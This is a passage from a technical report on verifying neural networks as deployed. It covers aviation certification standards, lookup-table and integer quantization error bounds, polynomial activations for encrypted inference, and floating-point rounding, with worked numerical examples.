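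The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts even more weight on the shipped product. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that the FAA expects evidence that the deployed system meets its requirements, and is concerned that the planned international standard, ED-324/ARP6983, concentrates on the development process instead. The draft standard does require developers to preserve the trained model's performance in the implementation. They must check this after integration, because testing software and hardware items separately cannot establish it.

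According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the standard's first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. It will also exclude the two most critical of aviation's assurance levels. At the time, the committees aimed to publish it in June 2026.

EASA's 2024 paper is early, non-binding guidance. The agency published a proposed third issue in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). It had proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, and in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that it had not yet responded to the public comments.

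### Choosing which network to ship

Shipping g instead of f means the safety proof no longer depends on δ. The gap bound still helps to predict changes in accuracy, but developers can also measure those by testing. Removing the dependence matters most for deep networks. In the six-layer example, where the gap bound was 3,906 times the neuron error, an error of 0.0075 gives a bound of 29. No useful specification could tolerate a gap that large, but a solver might still verify the surrogate, and a test set would show whether it remains accurate.

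The case for keeping f is strong when it already has a long operating record or an approval, since a new network would need a new record and a new approval. If f also meets its specification with plenty of room, the margin has almost no downside. Keeping f also makes sense when another part of the system uses the network's slope, for example to optimise a plan. The slope of the three-piece tanh drops from 0.76 to 0.20 at z = 1, and such jumps can cause problems for methods designed for smooth functions.

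Deploying the surrogate g is more attractive before field testing begins, because there is less evidence to gather again. It also makes sense when limits are tight, when a property such as monotonicity can't be transferred by adding a margin, or when the hardware already computes piecewise-linear functions. These advantages apply only if g is accurate enough, since a specification usually covers a small part of what users need.

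Developers who have not yet trained the network can use piecewise-linear activations from the start and avoid the replacement. In Reddy and Gujral's experiments, networks trained this way matched the accuracy of those with smooth activations to within 0.1 percentage points on all four classification data sets. They tested only shallow networks and warn that approximation errors could grow in deeper ones and affect training.

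## Lookup tables and integer arithmetic in the deployed network

The program on the device may look up the network's activation function in a table instead of computing it, whether the function is smooth or piecewise linear. Phones and embedded processors often run networks in 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values, so a program can store the activation's output for each one. A proof about the surrogate then has to apply to a network that uses the table, and the smooth function matters only because the table's entries were computed from it.

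### How integer runtimes compute an activation

LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite, is Google's runtime for small devices. In Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, an integer code q stands for the real number (q − zero point) × scale, where the scale is the step between neighbouring values. Tanh outputs always have a step of 1/128 and run from −1 to 127/128, and sigmoid outputs have a step of 1/256 and run from 0 to 255/256. The step of the activation's input depends on the range the developers allow for its layer.

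Before the activation, the program multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit values and adds the products to a 32-bit constant. Unless it overflows, the sum is exact and doesn't depend on the order of the additions. The program then rounds the sum to an 8-bit code, which selects a table entry.

An older copy of the TensorFlow source code kept with Android (TensorFlow, 2017) fills the table while preparing the network. It converts each of the 256 codes to a real number, computes tanh or sigmoid in floating point, divides by the output step, rounds, and clamps the result to the permitted codes. Another variant of the source code uses fixed-point arithmetic (integers with an implied binary point) for 8-bit tanh, and 16-bit tanh also uses it. Developers therefore need to know which variant their build uses before they bound its error.

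Chip makers support lookup tables directly. TOSA, a standard set of basic operations for neural network hardware, includes a table operator. Arm's published pseudocode for it adds 128 to an 8-bit value to get the index of the table entry. Even activations that are already piecewise linear can be implemented as tables. According to its change log, Arm's Compute Library added a table for leaky ReLU in June 2022 and one for the sigmoid two months later. So even if the piecewise-linear surrogate itself is deployed, the device may read activation values from a table instead of evaluating the linear segments.

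GELU is less standardised. Google's specification has no entry for it, although a table operator can hold any function of one variable. I-BERT, a 2021 integer-only version of the language model BERT, approximated the error function inside GELU with a quadratic polynomial instead of a table. Floating-point code may also use a table. ML Platform's *Reimplement erf function* stores the error function at 513 points, 1/128 apart, and corrects each stored value with a short polynomial. The correction omits part of one Taylor term, which causes an error of about 10⁻⁷, negligible beside the error of any practical chord.

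### The error of a table

Let s be the input step and t the output step, and suppose the program rounds to the nearest code both times. The pre-activation z then moves by at most s/2 before the lookup, which changes the activation by at most Λ·s/2, where Λ is its steepest slope. Rounding the stored value adds at most t/2. The neuron error is therefore

e ≤ Λ·s/2 + t/2.

The input steps below are typical when inputs range over about ±4 for tanh and GELU and ±8 for the sigmoid. The output step for GELU has to cover values from −0.17 to 4.

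| Activation | Steepest slope | Input step | Output step | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 1 | 1/32 | 1/128 | 0.0195 |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/256 | 0.0098 |
| GELU | 1.13 | 1/32 | 1/60 | 0.0260 |

For tanh, four fifths of the bound comes from the input step. Widening the range from ±4 to ±16 makes that step four times as large and raises the bound to 0.066. Google's scheme gives all of a layer's activations the same scale, so one neuron with a wide range increases the error of every other neuron in the layer.

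Past the end of the range, the program returns the last entry. For tanh and the sigmoid, the bounds in the table still hold for every z if the range reaches the flat part of the curve. Neither lookup table can store exactly 1, but this adds an error of only one output step, where the slope contributes almost nothing. GELU keeps rising past 4 while its lookup table stays flat, so its bound holds only on a proved pre-activation range. The same is true of a tanh lookup table that stops before the curve flattens.

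An exact check is easy because the table has so few entries. Each code covers an interval of pre-activations of width s. Tanh is increasing, so its difference from the stored value is largest at one end of that interval, and 512 evaluations, rounded outwards, give the largest error on the whole range. For the tanh table above, this error is 0.0184, near z = ±0.203. GELU is not monotonic, so it needs one more evaluation at its minimum, near z = −0.75. The check should use the table from the shipped program, since a table recomputed from the formula would not reveal a fault in the code that fills the shipped one.

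These formulas assume that the program returns a single table entry. If it interpolates linearly between neighbouring entries, the activation is a series of connected chords and the chord formula applies. With entries 1/32 apart, the chord error for tanh is below 0.0001, so nearly all the remaining error comes from rounding.

### The running example in 8 bits

Suppose the deployed program r uses this tanh table in all four places in the running example. Each neuron error is at most 0.0195, just under the 0.02 assumed for nine equal chords. The Lipschitz bound of 0.09 and the bound of 0.07 that keeps the signs therefore also cover the gap between f and r.

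Three other roundings could add to the gap:

- **Weights.** With a weight step of 1/64, the output weights 1 and −0.5 are exactly 64 and −32 steps. With a step of 1/127, −0.5 falls between two codes and is off by 0.004. Wide layers suffer far more. In a layer with 100 inputs between −1 and 1, weight errors of 0.004 can shift a pre-activation by 0.4, twenty times the error of the tanh table. Rounding the weights before building the surrogate removes this term, because f, g and r then share the same weights.
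- **Inputs.** If the program rounds x1 and x2 to codes that still lie in [−1, 1], the specification needs no extra margin. The rounded input is another point of the region, and the proof already covers it. This would not work for a limit that depends on the input.
- **Output.** Rounding y to 8 bits over a range of ±1.5 adds about 0.006. The program avoids this by leaving the last sum in 32 bits.

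The gap bound gives a poor estimate of how large r's output can be. The smooth network peaks at 1.134, so with e = 0.0195 the best bound on r is 1.202, slightly too high to prove the limit of 1.2. Using the exact table error of 0.0184 lowers the bound to 1.198, which is below the limit.

Enumeration gives a much better answer because each first-layer table always receives one of 129 codes, from −2 to 2 in steps of 1/32. A program can compute y for all of the pairs, at most 16,641, in well under a second. The largest value is 147/128, or about 1.148, at x = (1, −0.84375). The table program's maximum is therefore only 0.015 above the smooth network's peak and comfortably within the limit.

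The enumeration has to use the same rounding rule as the program. In NVIDIA's *Quantization Schemes*, a value halfway between two codes rounds to the even one, while TensorFlow's table code rounds it away from zero. At x = (1, −0.875), both second-layer sums fall exactly halfway between codes. Rounding away from zero gives y = 1.141, and rounding to even gives 1.125. Both rules give the same maximum here, but they may not for other networks.

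### The surrogate against the table

If g is within 0.07 of f, and f is within 0.07 of r, then g is within 0.14 of r. To prove the limit of 1.2 for r, the surrogate with nine equal chords would have to stay below 1.2 − 0.14 = 1.06, but it reaches 1.124.

Comparing the chords with the table directly gives a slightly smaller bound than adding their separate error bounds, because their errors peak at different places. The separate bounds add up to 0.0385, while the largest difference between the two functions is 0.0318, near z = 0.42. With the signs kept, the gap bound is 3.5 times this difference, or 0.111, and the surrogate's limit is 1.089, so the proof still fails.

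Adding segments to the surrogate would not be enough, because the lookup table's error of 0.0184 would remain even if the surrogate were exact. Once the chord error is well below 0.0184, extra segments mostly slow the solver down. A smaller input step for the table would help more, if the hardware allows it.

The developers could instead fill the table with the surrogate's values. The program would run at the same speed, because reading an entry takes the same time whatever function produced it. The steepest of the nine chords has slope 0.984, so the table formula bounds the difference between the surrogate and its own table by 0.0193. The bound on the gap between g and r falls to 0.068, the surrogate's limit rises to 1.132, and the proof succeeds. The table approximates tanh slightly less accurately, as happens whenever developers deploy g instead of f.

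### Verifying the integer program

A verifier can also analyse the integer program directly, without a surrogate or margin. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, treat the network as an ordinary C program. They replace its inputs with unknown values, restrict these to the input region, and state the safety property as an assertion at the end. Frama-C, a static analysis tool, computes a range for every intermediate variable. ESBMC, a model checker for C, then translates the program into a formula over bits and passes it to an SMT solver, which either finds an input that violates the assertion or proves that none exists.

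Their opening example shows why the proof should account for the arithmetic. A network computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂), and its output must be at least 2.7. At x = (0.749, 0.498), the exact output is 2.745, but with six fractional bits they report 2.6867, which violates the bound.

The failure depends on how the program rounds. Rounding both inputs down to multiples of 1/64 gives an output of 2.6875, close to the reported figure. Rounding them to the nearest multiple gives inputs of 0.75 and 0.5 and an output of 2.75, which passes. One program can therefore pass and another fail on the same input, even if both use the same number format.

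For smooth activations, Sena and colleagues put a table into the C code. They prove that N equally spaced entries over an interval of length L keep the error below ε if

N ≥ 1 + L·Λ/ε.

For a sigmoid on [−20, 20] with ε = 0.01, the theorem gives a table of 1,001 entries. It allows for an input error of a whole step, so it also covers programs that round down. If the program rounds to the nearest entry, 501 entries would be enough. The theorem does not account for rounding in the stored outputs.

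The verifier uses this table, and its verdict applies to the device only if the device uses the same one. Sena and colleagues tested the effect of the table's input step on two small networks, a tanh classifier of iris flowers with one hidden layer of seven neurons and a sigmoid classifier of vowel images with hidden layers of ten and four. Refining the step from 0.1 to 0.01 changed one verdict out of 156, from a counterexample to a proof. With a step of 0.001, the solver ran out of memory on all 62 properties that had counterexamples. When they replayed the counterexamples found with the 0.01 step on a network without tables, all of them were genuine. A proof can't be checked by replay, so the proofs still depend on the table.

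Changing the word length changed more verdicts. One property of the iris network held at 8 bits, failed from 9 to 11 bits, and held again from 12 bits on. A property of the vowel network held up to 13 bits and had a counterexample at 14. Sena and colleagues suggest that these properties are close to failing, so any small change in the implementation can change the verdict. A proof for one word length therefore does not show that the property holds at a longer one, even though the longer one is closer to the trained network.

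*QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) provides the method as an open-source tool. It comes with tables for tanh and the sigmoid that are accurate to 0.002, and users can supply their own. Verifying a LiteRT network requires custom tables, because LiteRT's have only 256 entries and are much coarser. The tool also uses one number format for the whole network, whereas LiteRT mixes 8-bit values with 32-bit sums and has a new scale for each layer, so users would have to write those conversions into the C code by hand.

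Verification has become much faster. The median run took about 46 hours in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* (Sena, Alves and colleagues, 2020), while a 2021 method finished most runs on small and medium networks in minutes. The worst case is still harder than for exact arithmetic. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems and probably harder. The 2021 method verified one property on all 45 ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, but those use ReLU and need no activation tables. It also reserved 28 of its 32 bits for the integer part, so the verified networks computed in steps of 1/16.

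### Bounding the quantization error

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) bounds the gap between a trained ReLU network and its integer version. It extends differential verification to cover rounded activations as well as rounded weights. Earlier tools such as ReluDiff could handle only rounded weights. In a small example from the paper, rounding the weights alone causes an error of up to 0.044, and rounding the activations too raises it to 0.067.

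At each hidden neuron, the analysis adds half a step to the terms that ReluDiff uses, to account for the new rounding. An integer ReLU cannot exceed the largest code, so it is flat at both ends, while the original ReLU keeps rising. Depending on the ranges, a pair of neurons can be in any of 18 combinations of states, compared with nine for two ordinary ReLUs. The tool either keeps plain intervals for the differences or expresses them in terms of the network's inputs. The second option takes longer but preserves more of the cancellation.

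If the resulting bound is too large, QEBVerif encodes both networks in one mixed-integer linear program and searches for an input where their outputs differ by at least the claimed amount. This step is exact because both networks are piecewise linear apart from the rounding, which integer variables can describe. The tool also gives the solver its bounds on how much each hidden neuron differs between the two networks, as extra constraints.

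The tests used ACAS Xu and handwritten-digit networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons and values of 4 to 10 bits. For the digit networks, each task claimed that the score of the predicted class changes by less than some amount between 1 and 8 when any pixel varies by up to three grey levels. With 8 bits, the difference analysis alone proved the following numbers of claims, out of 150 per network:

| Hidden layers × neurons | Separate ranges, subtracted | Differences as intervals | Differences in terms of inputs |
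|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 64 | 135 | 136 |
| 2 × 100 | 0 | 66 | 108 |
| 3 × 100 | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| 2 × 512 | 1 | 50 | 128 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

Some of the unproved claims may be false. The analysis in terms of inputs lost its advantage on an ACAS Xu network with 4-bit values. On the smallest input regions, it proved none of the 25 claims, while subtracting separate ranges proved 15. With so few bits, each layer adds a large rounding error, and in the analysis these errors grow from layer to layer, whereas the integer network's values cannot leave their small range.

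The full method ran on all but the largest network, with an hour allowed for each task. Difference analysis alone settled 60.19% of the tasks. Adding the exact step raised this to 85.67%, and adding the extra constraints raised it to 88.59%. Part of the increase comes from disproving false claims, which the difference analysis cannot do. The largest network, with 4,890 neurons, has results only from the difference analysis.

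Even a proved bound on the gap between the two networks may be of limited use. If the bound is 8 on every score, the surrogate's top score must lead by more than 16 to guarantee that it remains the highest in the deployed network.

QEBVerif accepts only ReLU. Its difference analysis could be extended to a tanh table with the split used for surrogates, which works despite the table's jumps. Its exact step could not be extended in the same way, because one of the two networks would contain exponentials, but it could compare a chord surrogate with a table program. Both consist of finitely many straight pieces, so a mixed-integer program can describe the pair exactly, though each table may need up to 256 pieces.

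### A gap bound or a direct proof

Direct verification suits small networks with coarse arithmetic. In the running example, the error bound for an 8-bit table takes up the whole margin, but enumerating the codes shows that the table's actual effect is small. The contrast is greater in deeper networks. In the six-layer example, the tanh table would give a gap bound of about 76.

A gap bound works well with 16 bits. The TensorFlow code uses an input step of 1/4096 for 16-bit tanh and an output step of 1/32768. If its results were correctly rounded, the neuron error would be about 0.00014 and the running example's gap bound only 0.0005. The fixed-point formula adds its own error, which a program can measure exactly by checking all 65,536 possible inputs. A direct proof gains very little here, and the solver must handle twice as many bits per value as with 8 bits.

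The number of target devices also matters, because a direct proof holds for only one program with one set of rounding rules. Google accepts implementations that are not bit-exact and, instead of hard guarantees, offers test suites with tolerances for each operation, gathered from several models. A gap bound can account for this variation if the variation has a proven limit. For example, allowing every tanh output to be off by one more step of 1/128 raises the neuron error from 0.0195 to 0.0273 and the gap bound from 0.068 to 0.096. The same proof about the surrogate then covers every device within that tolerance, provided the specification leaves room for the larger gap bound.

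## Polynomial activations in the deployed network

Programs that don't look up activations in a table compute them with a formula that usually contains a polynomial. Polynomials need only additions and multiplications, so they suit ordinary processors and are almost the only choice when the data are encrypted. On a fixed interval, a polynomial can approximate a smooth activation far more closely than a piecewise-linear interpolant can, but its error can become very large outside that interval.

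### Two formulas for GELU

Programs compute the normal probability in GELU from the error function, erf, which libraries approximate. The file *gelu_erf.comp*, from the language-model program llama.cpp, uses a formula from Abramowitz and Stegun's handbook that combines a polynomial with an exponential. According to wasmicro, another inference library, the formula's largest error is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. GELU multiplies this error by z/2, so the resulting error stays within 3 × 10⁻⁷ for z between −4 and 4. Such a limit is easy to check on every 32-bit input, because there are only about 4.3 billion of them. An exhaustive test of rten-vecmath compared its error function with a reference library's.

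The choice of GELU formula makes a much larger difference. The two common ones are

exact: z·(1 + erf(z/√2))/2,
tanh-based: z·(1 + tanh(√(2/π)·(z + 0.044715·z³)))/2.

*How the Two Elementary Function Approximations of GELU Came to Be* (Su Jianlin, 2020) recovers the coefficient 0.044715 by minimising the largest difference between the erf and tanh terms. The erf and tanh versions of GELU differ by at most about 0.00047, near z = ±2.7. A third version, z times the sigmoid of 1.702z, differs from the erf version by up to 0.020.

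JAX computes GELU with the tanh-based formula by default, while PyTorch uses the exact one. Someone who trains a network in PyTorch and rewrites it in JAX can therefore change every activation without noticing. The ONNX file format avoids this ambiguity because its *Gelu* operator has an attribute that records which formula the model uses, with the exact one as the default.

The verifier and the runtime should use the same formula. Otherwise, another 0.00047 must be added to each neuron's error. This is small compared with the error of a typical chord, but in the six-layer example it adds 1.8 to the gap bound.

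### The best polynomial on an interval

The best polynomial of degree at most n is the one whose largest error on the interval is smallest. A polynomial is best if its error reaches its maximum size at n + 2 or more points, with alternating signs. A better polynomial would have a smaller error at each of these points, so the difference between the two polynomials would also alternate in sign there. This difference would change sign at least n + 1 times, which is impossible for a nonzero polynomial of degree at most n.

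The best quadratic approximation to ReLU on [−1, 1] is z²/2 + z/2 + 1/16. It is too high by 1/16 at −1, 0 and 1, and too low by 1/16 at −1/2 and 1/2. Because the maximum error occurs with alternating sign at these five points, no cubic has a smaller maximum error.

For higher degrees, the Remez algorithm finds the best polynomial numerically:

1. Choose n + 2 points in the interval.
2. Solve a linear system for the polynomial whose errors at these points have equal size and alternating signs.
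3. Find the points where the error actually peaks, and replace the old points with them.
4. Repeat until all the peaks are equally high.

### Why smooth activations need lower degrees

Polynomials are smooth and ReLU has a corner at zero, so polynomials approximate it slowly as their degree grows. Bernstein showed that, for large n, the best polynomial of degree n has a maximum error of about 0.14·r/n on [−r, r]. Dividing the error by ten therefore requires about ten times the degree.

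For smooth functions, the rate depends on how the function behaves at complex numbers. Draw an ellipse in the complex plane with its foci at the ends of the interval, rescaled to [−1, 1], and let ρ be the sum of its half-axes. If the function is smooth everywhere inside the ellipse and at most M in size there, the error of a degree-n approximation is at most

4M·ρ^(−n)/(ρ − 1).

Each additional degree then divides the bound by ρ. Tanh's nearest poles, the points where it becomes infinite, are at ±πi/2, which limits ρ to about 2.06 on [−2, 2] and 1.47 on [−4, 4]. The sigmoid's nearest poles are twice as far away, at ±πi. Exact GELU has no poles, so ρ can be arbitrarily large, although M grows with it.

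For GELU on [−3, 3], ρ = 3 gives M of about 1,290 and an error below 10⁻⁶ at degree 20. The best error for ReLU at that degree is about 0.02, and reaching 10⁻⁶ would take a polynomial of degree about 420,000.

*Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) points out that the tanh-based GELU reintroduces the poles of tanh. This matters only at high accuracy, because a polynomial close to the tanh-based formula is also close to the exact GELU, so the best polynomial approximation errors for the two differ by at most 0.00047.

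GELU's advantage over ReLU shrinks on wide intervals. The two functions differ by at most 0.17, so on a scale of hundreds GELU's bend is almost indistinguishable from ReLU's corner. Tight pre-activation ranges therefore matter even more for polynomials than for chords.

### Outside the interval

On the running example's range of [−2, 2], truncating the Chebyshev series of tanh, a standard polynomial expansion, at degree 7 gives an error of at most 0.0032, less than half that of the optimal nine-segment replacement. Outside the interval, however, the highest power dominates. The polynomial is −1.6 at z = 3 and −38 at z = 4, while tanh is almost 1 at both points. The last of the nine chords, extended to z = 4, gives 1.19.

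If the next layer receives −38, the same polynomial returns more than 500 million. A single neuron outside its range can therefore ruin the whole output.

### Inference on encrypted data

With homomorphic encryption, a client encrypts an input, a server runs the network on it without being able to read it, and only the client can decrypt the result. The usual scheme for neural networks, CKKS, supports only addition, multiplication and rotation of a vector's entries, so the server has to replace every activation with a polynomial. *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026) reports that recent work has scaled encrypted inference to language models with 8 billion parameters.

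Higher degrees make the computation slower. CKKS permits only a limited number of successive multiplications, called levels, before a slow refresh. With a standard evaluation method, degree 27 uses six levels, degree 59 seven, degree 119 eight, and degree 247 nine. Designers have therefore tried to keep degrees low. *Stabilizing Inputs to Approximated Nonlinear Functions for Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (2019) used degrees from 2 to 6, and *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) describes a system that approximates GELU with degree 4. *AutoPoly-HE* (2026) automates the choice with a score that balances accuracy against the amount of encrypted computation required.

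Designers also need a range for each polynomial and usually estimate it by running the network on training data. *Training Large Scale Polynomial CNNs for E2E Inference over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) notes that these ranges often span hundreds. Its method reduces the error by retraining the network to shrink the ranges before fitting the polynomials.

### Realistic inputs that overflow

*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* measures how often overflows occur, counting one whenever any pre-activation falls outside the estimated range for which its polynomial was designed. In CKKS, a value that grows too large wraps around a fixed modulus and corrupts the message. The server cannot detect this because it handles only encrypted numbers.

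The paper searches for overflows by slightly rotating images, shifting them or adding noise. A gradient method adjusts these changes to push the pre-activations away from the middle of their ranges. It uses the original network's gradients, because optimising through the polynomials is numerically unstable.

The tests used GELU networks and data not used to estimate the ranges. For the digit network, this data came from a different handwriting dataset.

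| Network | Overflows on unchanged inputs | Overflows after the search | Overflows with proved ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit decisions | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Handwritten digits, 4 × 256 | 5.18% | 12.30% | 0% |
| CIFAR photographs, smaller network | 0% | 0.10% | 0% |
| CIFAR photographs, larger network | 0% | 46.70% | 0% |

The 46.7% is a worst-case figure, since none of the unchanged photographs caused an overflow. The search could rotate each photograph by up to 17 degrees and change each colour value by up to 15 of 255 levels. The altered photographs still look ordinary, so an honest user could send one. The digits are more direct evidence of the risk, because one in twenty overflowed without any search. On a subset of the digit inputs, the paper confirmed that every overflow corrupted the encrypted computation.

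### Building the network from proved ranges

The paper's remedy constructs the polynomial network one layer at a time:

1. A verifier computes sound pre-activation ranges that allow for the polynomial errors in earlier layers.
2. The Remez algorithm fits a polynomial to each neuron's own range.
3. The program bounds the polynomial's error by comparing it with the piecewise polynomial already proved to lie within 10⁻¹⁰ of GELU.
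4. It passes this error bound on to the range calculation for the next layer.

The comparison function in step 3 consists of six pieces of degree 15 and two straight tails. On each piece, its difference from the fitted polynomial is a polynomial, which can be largest only at an end of the piece or where its slope is zero. The program finds the points of zero slope as eigenvalues of a matrix. The proof assumes that the computed eigenvalues are correct, so it does not cover rounding errors in computing them.

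Giving each neuron its own polynomial adds almost nothing to the running time. CKKS packs many numbers into one encrypted vector and multiplies them at once, so each entry can have different coefficients as long as all polynomials in the layer have the same degree. At degree 100, using separate polynomials reduced the proved gap on a digit network at least 18-fold compared with one polynomial per layer.

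The wider proved ranges can reduce accuracy. For the larger CIFAR network, accuracy fell from 77.28% to 75.13% at degree 247 and to 65.20% at degree 119. For the smaller networks, accuracy fell by at most 0.06 percentage points when the degrees were high enough. Training penalties encouraged small weights, and therefore narrower ranges, in all the networks.

### The proved gaps as margins

Once the polynomials are fixed, the paper uses its extension of VeryDiff to bound the output gap over the full input region. The output ranges below come from sample data and give a sense of scale.

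| Network | Degree | GELU network's outputs | Proved gap, ReLU | Proved gap, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit decisions | 27 | −4.5 to 2.9 | 0.75 | 0.0000038 |
| Digits, 4 × 256 | 119 | −18.9 to 25.0 | 2.93 | 0.000308 |
| Digits, 6 × 256 | 119 | −40.3 to 16.7 | 9.34 | 0.046 |
| CIFAR, smaller | 247 | −13.9 to 17.2 | 49.08 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR, larger | 247 | −14.7 to 20.3 | 111.40 | 18.64 |

For a classification to transfer, the top score must lead by more than twice the gap. For the 4 × 256 digit network with GELU, a lead of 0.00062 is enough, so this requirement matters only for near ties. The corresponding ReLU network requires a lead of 5.86, which will rule out many images. The smaller CIFAR network with GELU requires a lead of 1.86, which confident classifications may well exceed.

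The gap bound of 18.64 for the larger CIFAR network is too large to give a useful classification margin. It requires a lead of 37.28, but the lowest and highest outputs in the sample are only 35 apart. The network is still proved not to overflow, and its measured accuracy suggests that typical gaps are much smaller than the bound. The evidence is clearer for the ReLU version, whose accuracy did not fall at all despite a proved gap of 111. A specification about a small region around one image could use a separate gap bound for that region.

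The gap of 0.000308 for a whole digit network is smaller than the difference between exact GELU and the tanh-based version at a single neuron. The bound is for exact GELU, so it would not apply if the original network used the tanh-based version.

The mistake in the theorem's offset formula may also have made some of the published gaps too small, if the software uses the formula as printed.

Encryption adds random noise, which the paper measured on samples but did not include in the proof. The noise was around 10⁻⁷ for the digit networks and 10⁻⁴ for the CIFAR networks, far below the gaps in the table. But on a small electricity-forecasting network it was about 10⁻⁶, larger than the proved gap of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. A margin for the encrypted program has to cover both the noise and the proved gap. Manino lists a probabilistic treatment of the noise as future work.

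### LiGAR and ZonoPoly

Two earlier methods from the same line of work are limited to ReLU. Manino, Magri and colleagues (2023) introduced one of them, LiGAR, in *Certified Private Inference on Neural Networks via Lipschitz-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. LiGAR starts from a permitted output gap and chooses polynomial degrees to meet it. Like the method of Schwartz and colleagues, it bounds the output gap by a weighted sum of neuron errors. It then divides the permitted gap to minimize the sum of the polynomial degrees.

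The error of a degree-n polynomial approximation to ReLU falls only in proportion to 1/n, so the best degree for a neuron is proportional to the square root of its sensitivity, if the ranges are similar. With chords, the best number of segments was proportional to the cube root of sensitivity. In the six-layer example, the first layer would get polynomials of 56 times the degree of the last layer's, compared with about 15 times as many segments if chords were used.

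Manino and colleagues tested LiGAR on a digit network with six layers of 256 neurons and a permitted gap of 0.01. LiGAR allowed neuron errors of roughly 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Approximating ReLU on [−1, 1] to within even the largest of these errors would require a polynomial of degree 14,000, but standard fitting methods become unstable at degrees in the hundreds. The experiments therefore added errors to the network instead of using polynomials. The largest output error observed on test images was between 14 and about 1,800 times smaller than the permitted gap, depending on the size of the input regions.

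*Certified Error Analysis of Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Networks* (Kern, Manino and Sinz, 2025) presents ZonoPoly, which computes actual polynomial coefficients and uses zonotopes for both the ranges and the gap. The 2026 method replaces the zonotope ranges with those of a stronger verifier. On the 4 × 256 ReLU network, this reduced the proved error by a factor of only about 1.2. The GELU network's proved gap is about 9,500 times smaller than the ReLU network's, so the choice of activation mattered far more than the better ranges. The two networks have different trained weights but similar accuracies.

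### The smooth network as a common reference

A solver for piecewise-linear networks cannot directly verify a high-degree polynomial network. But the surrogate g and the polynomial program r both approximate the smooth network f, so the gap between g and r is at most the sum of the bounds on their gaps from f, as it was for lookup tables. Both bounds must use the same norm, cover the same inputs and refer to the same GELU formula.

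In the running example, the degree-7 polynomial has a neuron error of at most 0.0032. Keeping the signs multiplies this by 3.5, which bounds the gap between f and r by about 0.011. The surrogate with nine equal chords is within 0.07 of f, so the total margin is 0.081 and the surrogate's limit is 1.119. The proof fails because this surrogate reaches 1.124. The optimal nine-segment replacement reduces the total margin to 0.037 and raises the limit to 1.163. The proof must then succeed, because that surrogate cannot exceed 1.160.

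The nine equal chords are also enough if the solver uses error variables. The solver then proves that f stays below about 1.167, and adding 0.011 shows that r stays below 1.178. The step from f to r needs only a bound on f's output, so any method that verifies f can supply that bound.

Using f as the reference also makes the bounds reusable. Comparing three surrogates with four polynomial programs takes seven bounds on the gap to f, instead of twelve direct comparisons. A direct comparison may still give a smaller bound, as it did for the lookup table.

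For a network trained with ReLU, the gap between f and g is zero because f is already piecewise linear, but the polynomial gap is large. With GELU, the polynomial gap can be tiny, but the chords introduce a gap between f and g. GELU is usually the better choice for encrypted inference, because reducing the chord gap with more segments slows down only the verifier, while reducing the polynomial gap with a higher degree slows down every encrypted query.

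## Rounding and operation order on the deployed machine

A program can implement exactly the activation functions that the verifier analysed and still return different outputs, because it rounds after almost every addition and multiplication. The size of the rounding errors depends on the number format and the order of operations. The software that runs the network, rather than the network file, usually determines both.

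### Why the order matters

A floating-point number has an exponent and a fixed number of significant digits, about 7 decimal digits in single precision (32 bits) and 16 in double precision (64 bits). When a program adds a small number to a large one, the last digits of the small one fall off the end. A double-precision example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) loses all of them:

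(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Near 10²⁰, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to one of them leaves it unchanged. The terms in a neuron's weighted sum rarely differ this much in size, but adding them still loses some digits in the same way, and which digits are lost depends on the order of addition.

The order of operations can change without any change to the program. Thinking Machines, an AI company, repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results every time. But multiplying one row alone gave a different answer from multiplying it with 2,047 others, because the library divides the sums among the processor's cores differently for different batch sizes. The largest difference was 1,669, in sums whose terms' absolute values total about two billion. A user's result on a shared server can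 therefore depend on how many other people are sending requests.

PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) does not guarantee bit-for-bit identical results across releases or platforms, or between CPUs and GPUs. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, convolutions use a mode called TF32 by default, which reads only the first 10 of each input's 23 fractional bits. In the same mode, AMD's MI300 rounds its running sums down, while NVIDIA's hardware rounds to the nearest value. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that compilers choose between algorithms automatically, runtimes merge layers, and math libraries round functions such as tanh differently.

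### A rounding term for the margin

A bound that holds for every order avoids having to know which one the machine uses. Let u be the largest relative error of a single rounding. Jeannerod and Rump, in *Improved Error Bounds for Inner Products in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, prove that a computed sum of n products w_k·x_k differs from the exact sum by at most

n·u·Σ|w_k·x_k|,

provided that the machine rounds to nearest and no value becomes too large or too small for the format. A neuron's constant counts as one more product. The bound depends on the absolute values of the terms, so it can be large even when the terms nearly cancel and the sum is small.

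The result enters the gap analysis as another neuron error. If rounding shifts a pre-activation by at most ρ, and the library's activation function is off by at most m, the neuron's output is off by at most Λ·ρ + m, where Λ is again the steepest slope. The layer recursion then carries this error to the network's output.

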